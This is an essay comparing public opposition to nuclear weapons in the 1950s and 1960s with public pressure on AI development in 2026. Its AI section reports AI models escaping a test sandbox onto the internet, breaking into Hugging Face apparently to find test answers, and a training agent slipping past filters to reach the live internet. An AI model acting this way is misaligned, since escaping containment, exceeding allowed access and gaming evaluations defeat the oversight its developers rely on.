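Switzerland was also neutral, democratic and heavily armed. In July 1958 its government said the army should have the most effective weapons available, including nuclear ones. The Swiss peace movement responded with a popular initiative, which lets citizens force a national vote on changing the constitution. The proposed amendment would have banned making, importing, storing or using nuclear weapons on Swiss territory.

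On 1 April 1962, 65.2% of Swiss voters rejected the ban. An amendment also needed a majority in most of the 22 cantons, the states that make up Switzerland, but only four voted yes. These were French-speaking Neuchâtel, Vaud and Geneva, and Italian-speaking Ticino. According to the Bundesamt für Statistik's *Verbot der Atomwaffen*, support was 70.7% in Neuchâtel but 7.7% in German-speaking Appenzell Innerrhoden. *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (Bolliger 2010) attributes the defeat to the majority in the German-speaking part of the country.

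In May 1963 the Swiss voted on a milder proposal, which would have given voters the final say on any decision to acquire nuclear weapons. It lost by 62.2% to 37.8%, which left the decision to parliament (Bolliger 2010, *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*). Only men took part, since Swiss women could not vote in national elections or referendums until 1971. In Sweden, women had led the opposition inside the governing party.

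Switzerland, also a neutral democracy, never built a bomb either. Its officials kept studying the option until 1988, but their work was much less advanced than Sweden's. Swiss voters had twice refused to restrict the government, but the votes did not order anyone to build a weapon, and many people who voted no may just have wanted to keep the choice open, as Erlander did. A country could evidently stay non-nuclear without a public majority against the bomb, so the 69% in Sweden does not by itself explain why Sweden never built one.

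### West Germany and Britain

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the agreements that let it join NATO. West Germans then argued over whether their army should have missiles and aircraft that could deliver American warheads. In April 1957 Adenauer described small nuclear weapons as little more than an advance in artillery. Eighteen leading West German physicists replied that none of them would help to make, test or use such weapons. Adenauer's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies still won an outright majority that September.

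In March 1958 the opposition Social Democrats, trade unionists and Protestant clergy launched a campaign called Kampf dem Atomtod ("Fight Atomic Death"). Polls showed that large majorities agreed with them, and hundreds of thousands of people joined rallies. Parliament approved the equipment that same month. The Social Democrats then tried to hold referendums in cities and states they governed. In July the Christian Democrats won a majority in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, and later that month the constitutional court stopped the referendums. The Social Democrats soon withdrew from the campaign.

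Many West Germans disliked nuclear weapons but did not vote on that basis. The campaign had no strong ally inside the government, so Adenauer could wait for it to fade. West Germany still built no bomb, mainly because it had promised in 1954 not to and depended on its allies. That promise was somewhat less secure than voters knew. In April 1958 the French, Italian and West German defence ministers secretly agreed to share the cost of a French plant that could have enriched uranium for weapons. De Gaulle, not the protesters, ended the arrangement that summer.

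The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) had a harder task, because it wanted Britain to give up a weapon it already had. The campaign started in February 1958, eleven years after ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb and shortly after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. Each Easter, growing crowds marched between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston.

In October 1960 CND's supporters won a vote at the Labour Party conference for Britain to give up nuclear weapons unilaterally. The party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, promised to "fight and fight and fight again" to reverse it. Trade unions voted on behalf of all their members, so a few large unions could decide the result. Several unions changed sides over the following year, and the 1961 conference overturned the policy by a wide margin.

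Even a lasting victory would have changed little at first, because the Conservatives were in power and didn't have to follow Labour policy. They had cancelled Britain's main missile project, Blue Streak, in April 1960 because it was expensive and easy to destroy on the ground, not because of public opposition. They later arranged to buy American missiles for British submarines. When Labour returned to office in 1964, it kept the submarine programme and only reduced the planned number of submarines from five to four.

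### Did countries without contested elections do anything differently?

The Soviet and Chinese governments could not lose an election over the bomb. They even organised mass opposition to it when that suited them. In 1950 the Soviet government reported that 115 million of its citizens, practically every adult, had signed a Communist-led appeal to ban atomic weapons. China reported more than 200 million signatures, and less than five years later its leaders decided to build a bomb.

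If voters slowed weapons development, these two countries would probably have moved faster than the three democracies that also built hydrogen bombs. One way to check is to compare how long each country took to get from its first nuclear test to its first test of a full hydrogen bomb.

| Country | First nuclear test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 2.7 |
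| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5.1 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6.2 |
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7.3 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8.5 |

China was by far the fastest to go from a first atomic bomb test to a first hydrogen bomb test. Britain took less time than the Soviet Union, even though British protest grew sharply between the two tests. The United States had to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, while the later countries knew that it was. French designers struggled for years to find a design that worked. These differences probably explain more of the variation in speed than elections do. Arsenal sizes in 1960 also don't suggest that voters held governments back, since the United States had more than 18,000 warheads and the Soviet Union had about 1,600.

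Elections and free speech made a clearer difference to people who lived near the test sites. Villagers around Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, had no safe way to protest for forty years. When Soviet politics opened up in 1989, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov quickly formed. According to Harrison, it forced the authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 planned tests, and the site closed two years later. The Cold War was ending by then, which made the tests easier to give up, but the speed of the change suggests that people had opposed them for some time.

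### Would restraint by democracies alone have mattered?

Opposition would probably not have stopped the Soviet Union. Stalin had decided to build a bomb whatever the United States did, and Sakharov later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint on the hydrogen bomb as a trick or a sign of weakness.

Public opposition could do more to stop new countries from getting the bomb, because many of the likely candidates were democracies. In early 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave Kennedy a secret list, reproduced in Asterisk, of eight countries that might have nuclear weapons within ten years. Their later histories offer a rough comparison.

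| Country on McNamara's list | Contested elections | American protection | Built a nuclear explosive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Assumed, without a treaty | No |
| West Germany | Yes | Yes, through NATO | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, by treaty | No |
| Australia | Yes | Yes, by treaty | No |
| Israel | Yes | No treaty | Yes, by 1967 |
| India | Yes | No | Yes, tested in 1974 |
| South Africa | For the white minority only | No | Yes, later dismantled |
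| China | No | No | Yes, tested in 1964 |

American protection matches the outcomes much better than elections do. All four countries that held back had it or thought they had it, and none of the other four did. But Washington also pressed the countries it protected not to build bombs, and the table doesn't show how much of their restraint came from protection and how much from pressure. Protection made restraint easier but did not guarantee it. Britain and France, which had their first bombs before McNamara wrote his list, built them despite belonging to NATO.

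### What the comparison can show

There are too few countries to hold everything else constant. Sweden and Switzerland are the best pair to compare, but they differed in technical progress as well as in public opinion. The Swiss votes and CND's failure do not prove that opposition was unimportant in Sweden. The best evidence on Sweden is the order of events and what Erlander wrote privately about his party.

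Three conditions helped the Swedish opponents. The programme was at an early stage, so there was no stockpile to give up or separation plant to close. The governing party was divided, so Thorsson could threaten its unity from within, whereas CND and the West German campaign worked through parties that were out of power. Finally, the armed forces came to believe that American protection could substitute for a Swedish bomb.

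Some of these conditions were also present in countries where opposition achieved less. Denmark and Japan kept American nuclear weapons off part of their territory while relying on American protection, and Denmark's governing coalition included a party that opposed the weapons. West Germany also had American protection, but its campaign against nuclear weapons failed. Of the countries compared here, only Sweden both met all three conditions and gave up a serious weapons programme, so these cases don't show whether two conditions would have been enough.

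## Did public opinion restrain use more than development?

Public opinion probably did more to prevent the use of nuclear weapons than to slow their development. Sweden stopped before it had a bomb, but the countries that already had nuclear weapons kept building them. None of those countries has used one in war since Nagasaki, even against enemies without nuclear weapons. Public opinion was only one of several restraints on use, though, and American leaders seem to have worried more about people abroad than about their own voters.

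### The nuclear taboo

*The Nuclear Taboo*, by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), argues that leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons not only because of deterrence but also because of a taboo. The taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, which is different from the fact that nobody has done it since 1945. Deterrence, the usual explanation, is the fear of retaliation in kind, but Tannenwald points out that the United States had little retaliation to fear for about ten years after 1945. The United States later accepted defeat in Vietnam, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons on opponents that had none.

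Few Americans believed this at the end of the war. In a poll that November, 53.5% supported dropping both bombs on Japan and another 22.7% wished Truman had quickly used many more, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, describes how the belief spread. Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands and reserved for himself the decision to use them. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped nuclear weapons with chemical and biological weapons in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction". From 1954 the protest movement taught people to think of the bomb as a kind of poison as well as an explosive. Each year without a nuclear attack made any future attack a bigger break with custom. Tannenwald does not claim that any of this stopped governments from building weapons, and Truman himself began an enormous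 build-up.

Most of the protest came after the Korean War, so it can't explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons there. The main exception is the Communist-led appeal of 1950, which Tannenwald credits with 500 million signatures, most of them reported by the Soviet and Chinese governments.

### Korea, 1950–53

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led the United Nations force that defended the South. In late August, when that force faced possible defeat, Gallup asked Americans whether the country should use the atom bomb in the war. Sixty percent said no and 28% said yes, although most Americans supported using it first in an all-out war with Russia.

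The Joint Chiefs also opposed using the bomb in Korea, for military reasons. They thought the stockpile was too small to use up in Asia when Europe mattered more, and they saw few good targets. They also thought enemies elsewhere might fear the bomb less if it failed to decide the war.

State Department officials worried about opinion abroad. One warned in November that the world regarded the atom bomb as a "peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". He thought using it would therefore seriously harm the United States, even if ordinary bombs could have achieved the same military result.

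At the end of that month Chinese troops entered the war in a surprise offensive, and Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb was under consideration. Attlee hurried to Washington to find out what he meant. Third World officials suggested that Americans were willing to use the bomb on Asians but not on Europeans. The Joint Chiefs now listed world opinion and the risk of a wider war among their reasons for holding back. Truman never ordered a nuclear strike, although in April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, received authority to launch one if China made a major air attack from outside Korea.

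In November 1951 Gallup asked whether United Nations forces should use the bomb "on enemy military targets in Korea". This time 40% said yes and another 10% gave qualified support. Support may have grown as the war dragged on, but people may also have found it easier to approve of bombing military targets, or of a decision by the United Nations. Gallup says the reason is unclear. When the firm asked what the country should do next, without suggesting any answers, only 9% mentioned the bomb.

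Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and wanted to end the Korean War quickly. By then the stockpile had grown to about 1,200 bombs, including small ones for the battlefield, so scarcity was no longer a reason to hold back. His National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times that spring. In Tannenwald's account of the minutes, Eisenhower called the bomb "simply another weapon in our arsenal", and on 31 March he and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" around it. Dulles complained at the same meeting that world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb, although the country was "spending such vast sums on the production of weapons we cannot use".

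On 20 May the council nevertheless approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. General Lawton Collins explained that American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, making them better targets for the bombs. The plan would take effect the following year. Within weeks China accepted terms, and the two sides signed an armistice in July.

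### How much of the restraint was public opinion?

Nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. In his memoirs he said he was ready to use atomic weapons if necessary. Tannenwald accepts that China's decision to settle was partly responsible for the outcome, but credits the taboo with preventing casual use of the bomb and so gaining time.

That more limited claim is convincing because Eisenhower and Dulles resented the taboo and had no reason to exaggerate it to each other. Admiral Arthur Radford, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs that August, made a similar complaint about paying for weapons and then holding back from using them because of public opinion.

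The military objections are harder to weigh. Tannenwald notes that officers who favoured using the bomb tended to find good targets in Korea, while those who opposed it did not. She also suggests that distaste for nuclear weapons had delayed training for their use on the battlefield. Both points are plausible, but if the taboo can produce practical objections, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the taboo as an explanation. The small stockpile of 1950 was a real problem regardless of how anyone felt about the bomb.

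Alliance reasons for restraint overlap with public opinion. The United States needed Britain as an ally, and British ministers had to answer to voters who disliked the bomb. The British government would also have had reason to fear a wider war regardless of public opinion, because Soviet forces were much closer to London than to Washington.

Some leaders also had moral objections. Truman later said that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with American restraint there, and that he and his colleagues had thought nuclear weapons wrong and militarily undesirable. Tannenwald doubts that opinion mattered so little. In early 1968, for example, American commanders set up a secret group to study nuclear options for defending the besieged marines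 at Khe Sanh, but officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak to the press.

### Would the public have objected?

Several political scientists doubt that most Americans share the taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave people fictional crises and varied how well nuclear weapons would work compared with conventional ones. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. Support rose dramatically when the nuclear option was better at destroying an important target, and those who still objected mostly feared setting a precedent for other countries. Press told Pacific Standard, in *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, that the team had expected a strong aversion.

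In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) then gave survey respondents a choice like Truman's in 1945. American troops were fighting a ground war in Iran that they would eventually win, but a nuclear attack on an Iranian city could end it sooner. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60% of respondents would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

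*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a later set of experiments that used the same story but varied the number of American soldiers at risk. The 2,957 participants were Americans, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats by design. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of expected American deaths, from 100 up to 40,000. It was also higher when a strike would reduce those deaths from 8,000 to none than from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. People seem to have cared more about ending American losses than about the number of lives saved.

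These findings conflict with the August 1950 Gallup poll less than they first appear to. The experimenters told people that the bomb would work and, usually, that it would reduce American losses to zero. Gallup gave its respondents no such assurances, and in 1950 even the Joint Chiefs doubted that the bomb would be decisive. The higher support in 1951 for hitting military targets also fits the finding that people care about how useful the bomb would be.

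People can also oppose nuclear attacks in general but support a particular one. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83% of Americans said that it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area full of civilians, but most of them had presumably not just read a scenario in which the strike would save 20,000 soldiers. Hearing an argument may also change people's answers, as Sagan and Valentino found in 2025. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that a warning about setting a precedent reduced support for nuclear use even after people had heard counterarguments, while moral and legal arguments had much less effect.

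Opinion abroad mattered more in the Korean discussions, and officials may have misjudged that too. In April 1950 NSC 68, a major American strategy paper, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that many more people in western Europe would doubt it was just. But in experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz (2024) found that people were no less willing to support a nuclear strike by an allied or partner country than one by their own government. Schwartz reports in Lawfare that support for the foreign strikes was between 37% and 54%, although none of the targets had nuclear weapons. Neither experiment, however, covers people in Japan or Britain in 1950, who lived within reach of Soviet bombers and might have suffered if the war had spread.

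### Do officials respond to polls?

Leaders who follow public opinion could become more willing to order a nuclear strike if the public might support one. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested this by surveying 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones between October 2024 and January 2025. They recruited the employees, who worked on policy, online.

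Participants imagined they were national security adviser to the president or prime minister. In the first scenario, Iran killed about 4,700 of their country's troops in missile strikes that included nerve gas. They could recommend nuclear missiles, which had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, or conventional ones, which had a moderate chance and would do less damage nearby. The briefing also included an invented opinion poll. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81% opposed it.

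In a second scenario, North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, and in a third, India was deciding how to respond to a Pakistani nuclear attack. The table gives results for Iran and India. The first figure in each cell is for people who read that the public was opposed, and the second is for people who read that it was in favour.

| What participants considered likely | US government employees | UK government employees | UK parliamentarians |
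|---|---|---|---|
| They would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | 34% → 57% | 26% → 42% | 19% → 35% |
| Their own leader would prefer one | 48% → 67% | 37% → 59% | 23% → 36% |
| India's leader would prefer a nuclear strike on Pakistan | 61% → 82% | 58% → 83% | 64% → 77% |

The results for parliamentarians are the least certain. The 16-point difference in their advice on Iran amounts to about eight people, if the two groups were about the same size, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in what they expected of the prime minister was far from significant. But the effect on advice was about as large as among British government employees, and Smetana and colleagues note that Israeli legislators shifted by the same amount in an earlier experiment on conventional strikes.

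The polls had less effect in the North Korean case. Advice shifted by 9 to 11 points, and the change was statistically significant only among British government employees. Once an enemy has used a nuclear weapon, officials may think strategy matters more than opinion at home.

A third of the government employees saw no poll of their own public. Their answers generally fell between those of the other two groups, which suggests that public support encourages officials and public opposition discourages them.

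The experiment makes it more believable that opinion affected the decisions of the 1950s, but it can't show how much. Participants didn't face the consequences of their decisions, and few if any had ever advised a president on war. The invented polls were also more one-sided than anything Gallup found during the Korean War. Participants in 2024 had almost eighty years of non-use behind them, while Truman's advisers had only five. The researchers varied opinion at home, whereas Dulles was talking about opinion abroad.

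### Fewer uses, more weapons

After the Korean War, Eisenhower's government tried to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating them as available for use like other munitions, and in December 1954 NATO authorised its commanders to plan on using them promptly, even if the enemy had not used them. Dulles spent years arguing in public that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. But Tannenwald writes that by May 1957 Dulles had concluded that world opinion was not ready to accept nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look like a ruthless military power.

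Yet the American stockpile grew about fifteenfold between 1953 and 1960. Governments can therefore accept limits on using a weapon while developing it almost without restraint, at least for a time. Deterrence made this easier because it gave them a reason to own nuclear weapons they hoped never to use.

Not bombing China also left the United States with as many bombs as before, while a halt to production might have let the Soviet Union catch up. Most Americans opposed giving up weapons or tests unilaterally, so it makes sense that public opinion would restrain a particular attack more easily than it restrained the arms race.

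Opposition to use may even have encouraged some development. In 1957 Dulles argued that smaller weapons with less radiation need not cause "vast destruction and widespread harm to humanity", and hoped people would eventually accept them. The military wanted small weapons anyway, partly because they seemed cheaper than large conventional forces, so public revulsion was at most an extra reason to build them.

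Restraint on use alone was also easier to reverse. Eisenhower could have ended that restraint with a single order in 1953, because he had the bombs and an approved plan. A Swedish prime minister who changed his mind in 1966 would have needed years to build a weapon.

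## What has public pressure on AI changed so far?

By early December 2026, voters in dozens of American towns had banned or restricted data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Public pressure had not clearly stopped any company from developing a more powerful model. The leading companies slowed down a little that autumn, but mainly after their models had broken into other organisations' computers and some of their staff had protested.

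### What do Americans want?

In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Jobs are one reason, since 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years.

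People who use AI tend to be less afraid of it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 49% of adults saw AI as one more technology that people will learn to use, and 49% saw it as a threat to humans and society. Among those who used tools such as ChatGPT every day, 71% took the first view, compared with 35% of those who never used them, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). Using AI may reassure people, or people who distrust it may avoid it.

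Most Americans wanted slower AI development well before AI companies did. The figures below come from Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (a think tank), 2023 | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
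| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance quickly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% quickly |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The poll questions differ too much to show a trend. The Fox poll came closest to asking what people would give up for a slower pace, but "carefully" sounds like it requires little sacrifice, and voters could choose it without expecting China to pull ahead. In mid-September 2026, YouGov asked 2,051 adults about both the pace of AI development and competition with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and many more wanted to slow it down, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China.

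None of these results distinguishes support for a slowdown by the United States alone from support for one that China would join, the distinction that mattered most in the polls on nuclear tests. Someone who wants AI to slow down and America to stay ahead might well favour a joint agreement, but that is a guess until pollsters ask. Americans also don't feel they have a safe lead to give up. In another 2025 Gallup survey, only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025).

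It is also hard to tell how much people care about AI when they aren't asked about it. At the midterm elections in November 2026, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question named the subject, and it did not separate worry about powerful machines from worry about the buildings. An organiser in northern Florida said that when campaigners asked people about their lives, utility bills and data centres came up almost every time, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). That is closer to an unprompted answer, but it comes from one organiser in one area and is about data centres rather than AI more broadly.

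### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). At least 33 places voted for limits, and only one town, Harwood in North Dakota, sided with the industry.

Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, found a higher total of at least 50 measures over the whole of 2026. By 4 November voters had decided 47 of them, 46 in favour of tighter limits (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*). An earlier version of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five, so the movement grew quickly.

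The midterm votes on data centres were local, and only about six places chose outright bans, so headlines about ten states banning them exaggerate the result. The other measures included temporary halts, limits on energy use and rules requiring officials to get public approval before a project goes ahead, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure sets a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

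The best example of a vote blocking a particular project came earlier, in Monterey Park, California, where 88% of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres in June, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The ban covered at least one data centre that was almost ready to build. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) treats this as an exception, since protests against data centres had rarely succeeded.

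Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the November measures, and one campaign group claimed that technology companies and their allies had outspent it by about 100 to 1. Campaigners talked mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution, so many of these voters may not have been trying to slow AI. A company that paid for its own power supply might satisfy many of them and still train any models it wanted.

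A town also can't stop a company from building in the next county. The November votes are too recent to show how many projects will move and how many will be cancelled, but the case of Harwood suggests how little a local rule might achieve. Applied Digital wanted to build a large data centre there. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, a councillor said the company might have tried to take its site out of the town's jurisdiction if voters had approved a measure requiring public hearings for large projects. The data centre would then have stayed on the same site, and the town would have lost the tax revenue.

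The other midterm results may matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships, often after promising tougher rules for the industry. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate halt to data centre projects until the state has proper regulations. A halt across Texas would be much harder for companies to avoid than a ban in one town. But these are still promises, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what Congress will do about AI.

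### Campaigns against the models themselves

Other campaigns target AI development directly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, wants an international halt to training the most powerful models.

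Neither has got what it asked for. But Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* from Boston 25 News. They are suing under a California law against unfair competition, arguing that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. As evidence, they cite break-ins by AI models and warnings from the companies' own leaders. So far the suit has changed nothing for the companies or their customers,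 according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* from Tom's Guide.

State governments have gone to court too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

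Street protests have been small compared with the nuclear marches. On 9 November, police arrested five people who had blocked a staff entrance at Anthropic's offices in Manhattan. The protesters opposed the company's plan to sell shares to the public because they feared a financial crash, not the company's models.

### Pressure from inside the industry

In July 2026 OpenAI weakened the usual safeguards on two of its models to test how well they could exploit security flaws. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently in search of the test answers.

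About a week after OpenAI disclosed this, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace.

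The letter had 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They asked for the means to slow down, not for a pause, and some doubted even that. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Two non-profits helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so the pressure came partly from outside the AI companies.

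In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". One of Coxon's posts received more than 172 million views, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

Days later, on 12 September, came an essay by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, who wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The plan had three parts:

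- **Evaluators:** Outside experts would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Democracies:** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments.
- **The world:** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

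The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon supported the general idea.

Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a more capable group of models might do. He also argued in the essay that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

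But in 2023, 72% of voters had already told pollsters they wanted AI to slow down. The companies didn't slow down for three years, then changed their position within weeks of the break-in. The incidents therefore explain the timing much better than public opinion does. The Coxon warning complicates this a little, because it came from an insider but spread among the public. Amodei may have published when he did partly because so many people were suddenly paying attention.

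### How much did the companies slow down?

At first, none of the companies that supported pacing publicly named a model they would delay because of it, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that same month.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was looking for information during training. It was meant to use only a stored copy of the web, but it got through a gap in the filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused the training and testing of all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Training restarted on 1 October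 without a connection to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Florida's lawsuit probably gave OpenAI more reason to publicise its pause in training than to begin it. When the state asked the court to restrict OpenAI's new models, a spokesman replied that the company had paused training its most capable ones. But OpenAI had already named a specific technical failure as the reason, and it resumed training while Florida's request was still undecided.

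The companies have since announced longer delays. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company gave a model called GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of one it had held back to meet its safety standards. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. He gave security and alignment as the reasons. (Alignment means making a model reliably do what its developers intend.)

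These delays affected development as well as the release of finished products, so they count as a real constraint. But they are short, and the companies that chose them can end them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies. Under it, the government could block models it considered unsafe, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

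Public pressure may have had more influence on the White House. In September President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax". But on 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and make a committee of each board responsible for safety. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that the accord allows for these steps to be made law later.

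The midterms were five weeks away, and 67% of adults in the October AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Someone in the White House had probably thought about voters, but that is only an inference from the dates, and the companies had their own reasons to sign.

The accord is voluntary. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of a column from the news site Axios.

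### The case against the companies' proposals

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accuses these companies of regulatory capture. He believes they want rules that would protect them from competitors, rather than accepting limits reluctantly. He first made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025, after it supported a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about their work, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In his view, the company was using fear to win regulations that hurt start-ups.

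Sacks has since argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead everyone else, so they could slow down whenever they liked. "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote on 13 September, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He also argued that they had business reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could lead to huge lawsuits.

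He also argues that a large company can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over one family of models, whereas a small firm with many specialised models can't.

The argument about cost is a good objection to rules that cover everyone, but a weaker one to rules that apply only to the few most powerful models. Sacks was partly right about permission, since both companies later delayed work without a new law, but only by weeks. If either stopped for a year, the other might take its customers, which is why the employees had asked for an effort that covered everyone.

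If Sacks is right about lawsuits and customers, some of the caution of autumn 2026 came from neither public protest nor fear of catastrophe.

Critics who want more regulation distrust the companies too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Casar responded to the November essay by arguing that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, not just slow it down.

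China rejected the September proposal as well. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Without China, the third part of Amodei's plan has little chance, and opponents in Washington can keep arguing that a slowdown would be unilateral.

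### Has AI work moved or gone out of sight?

The public increasingly can't use the most powerful models. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, according to the column that Ya Libnan reprinted. Some staff want to stop training new ones.

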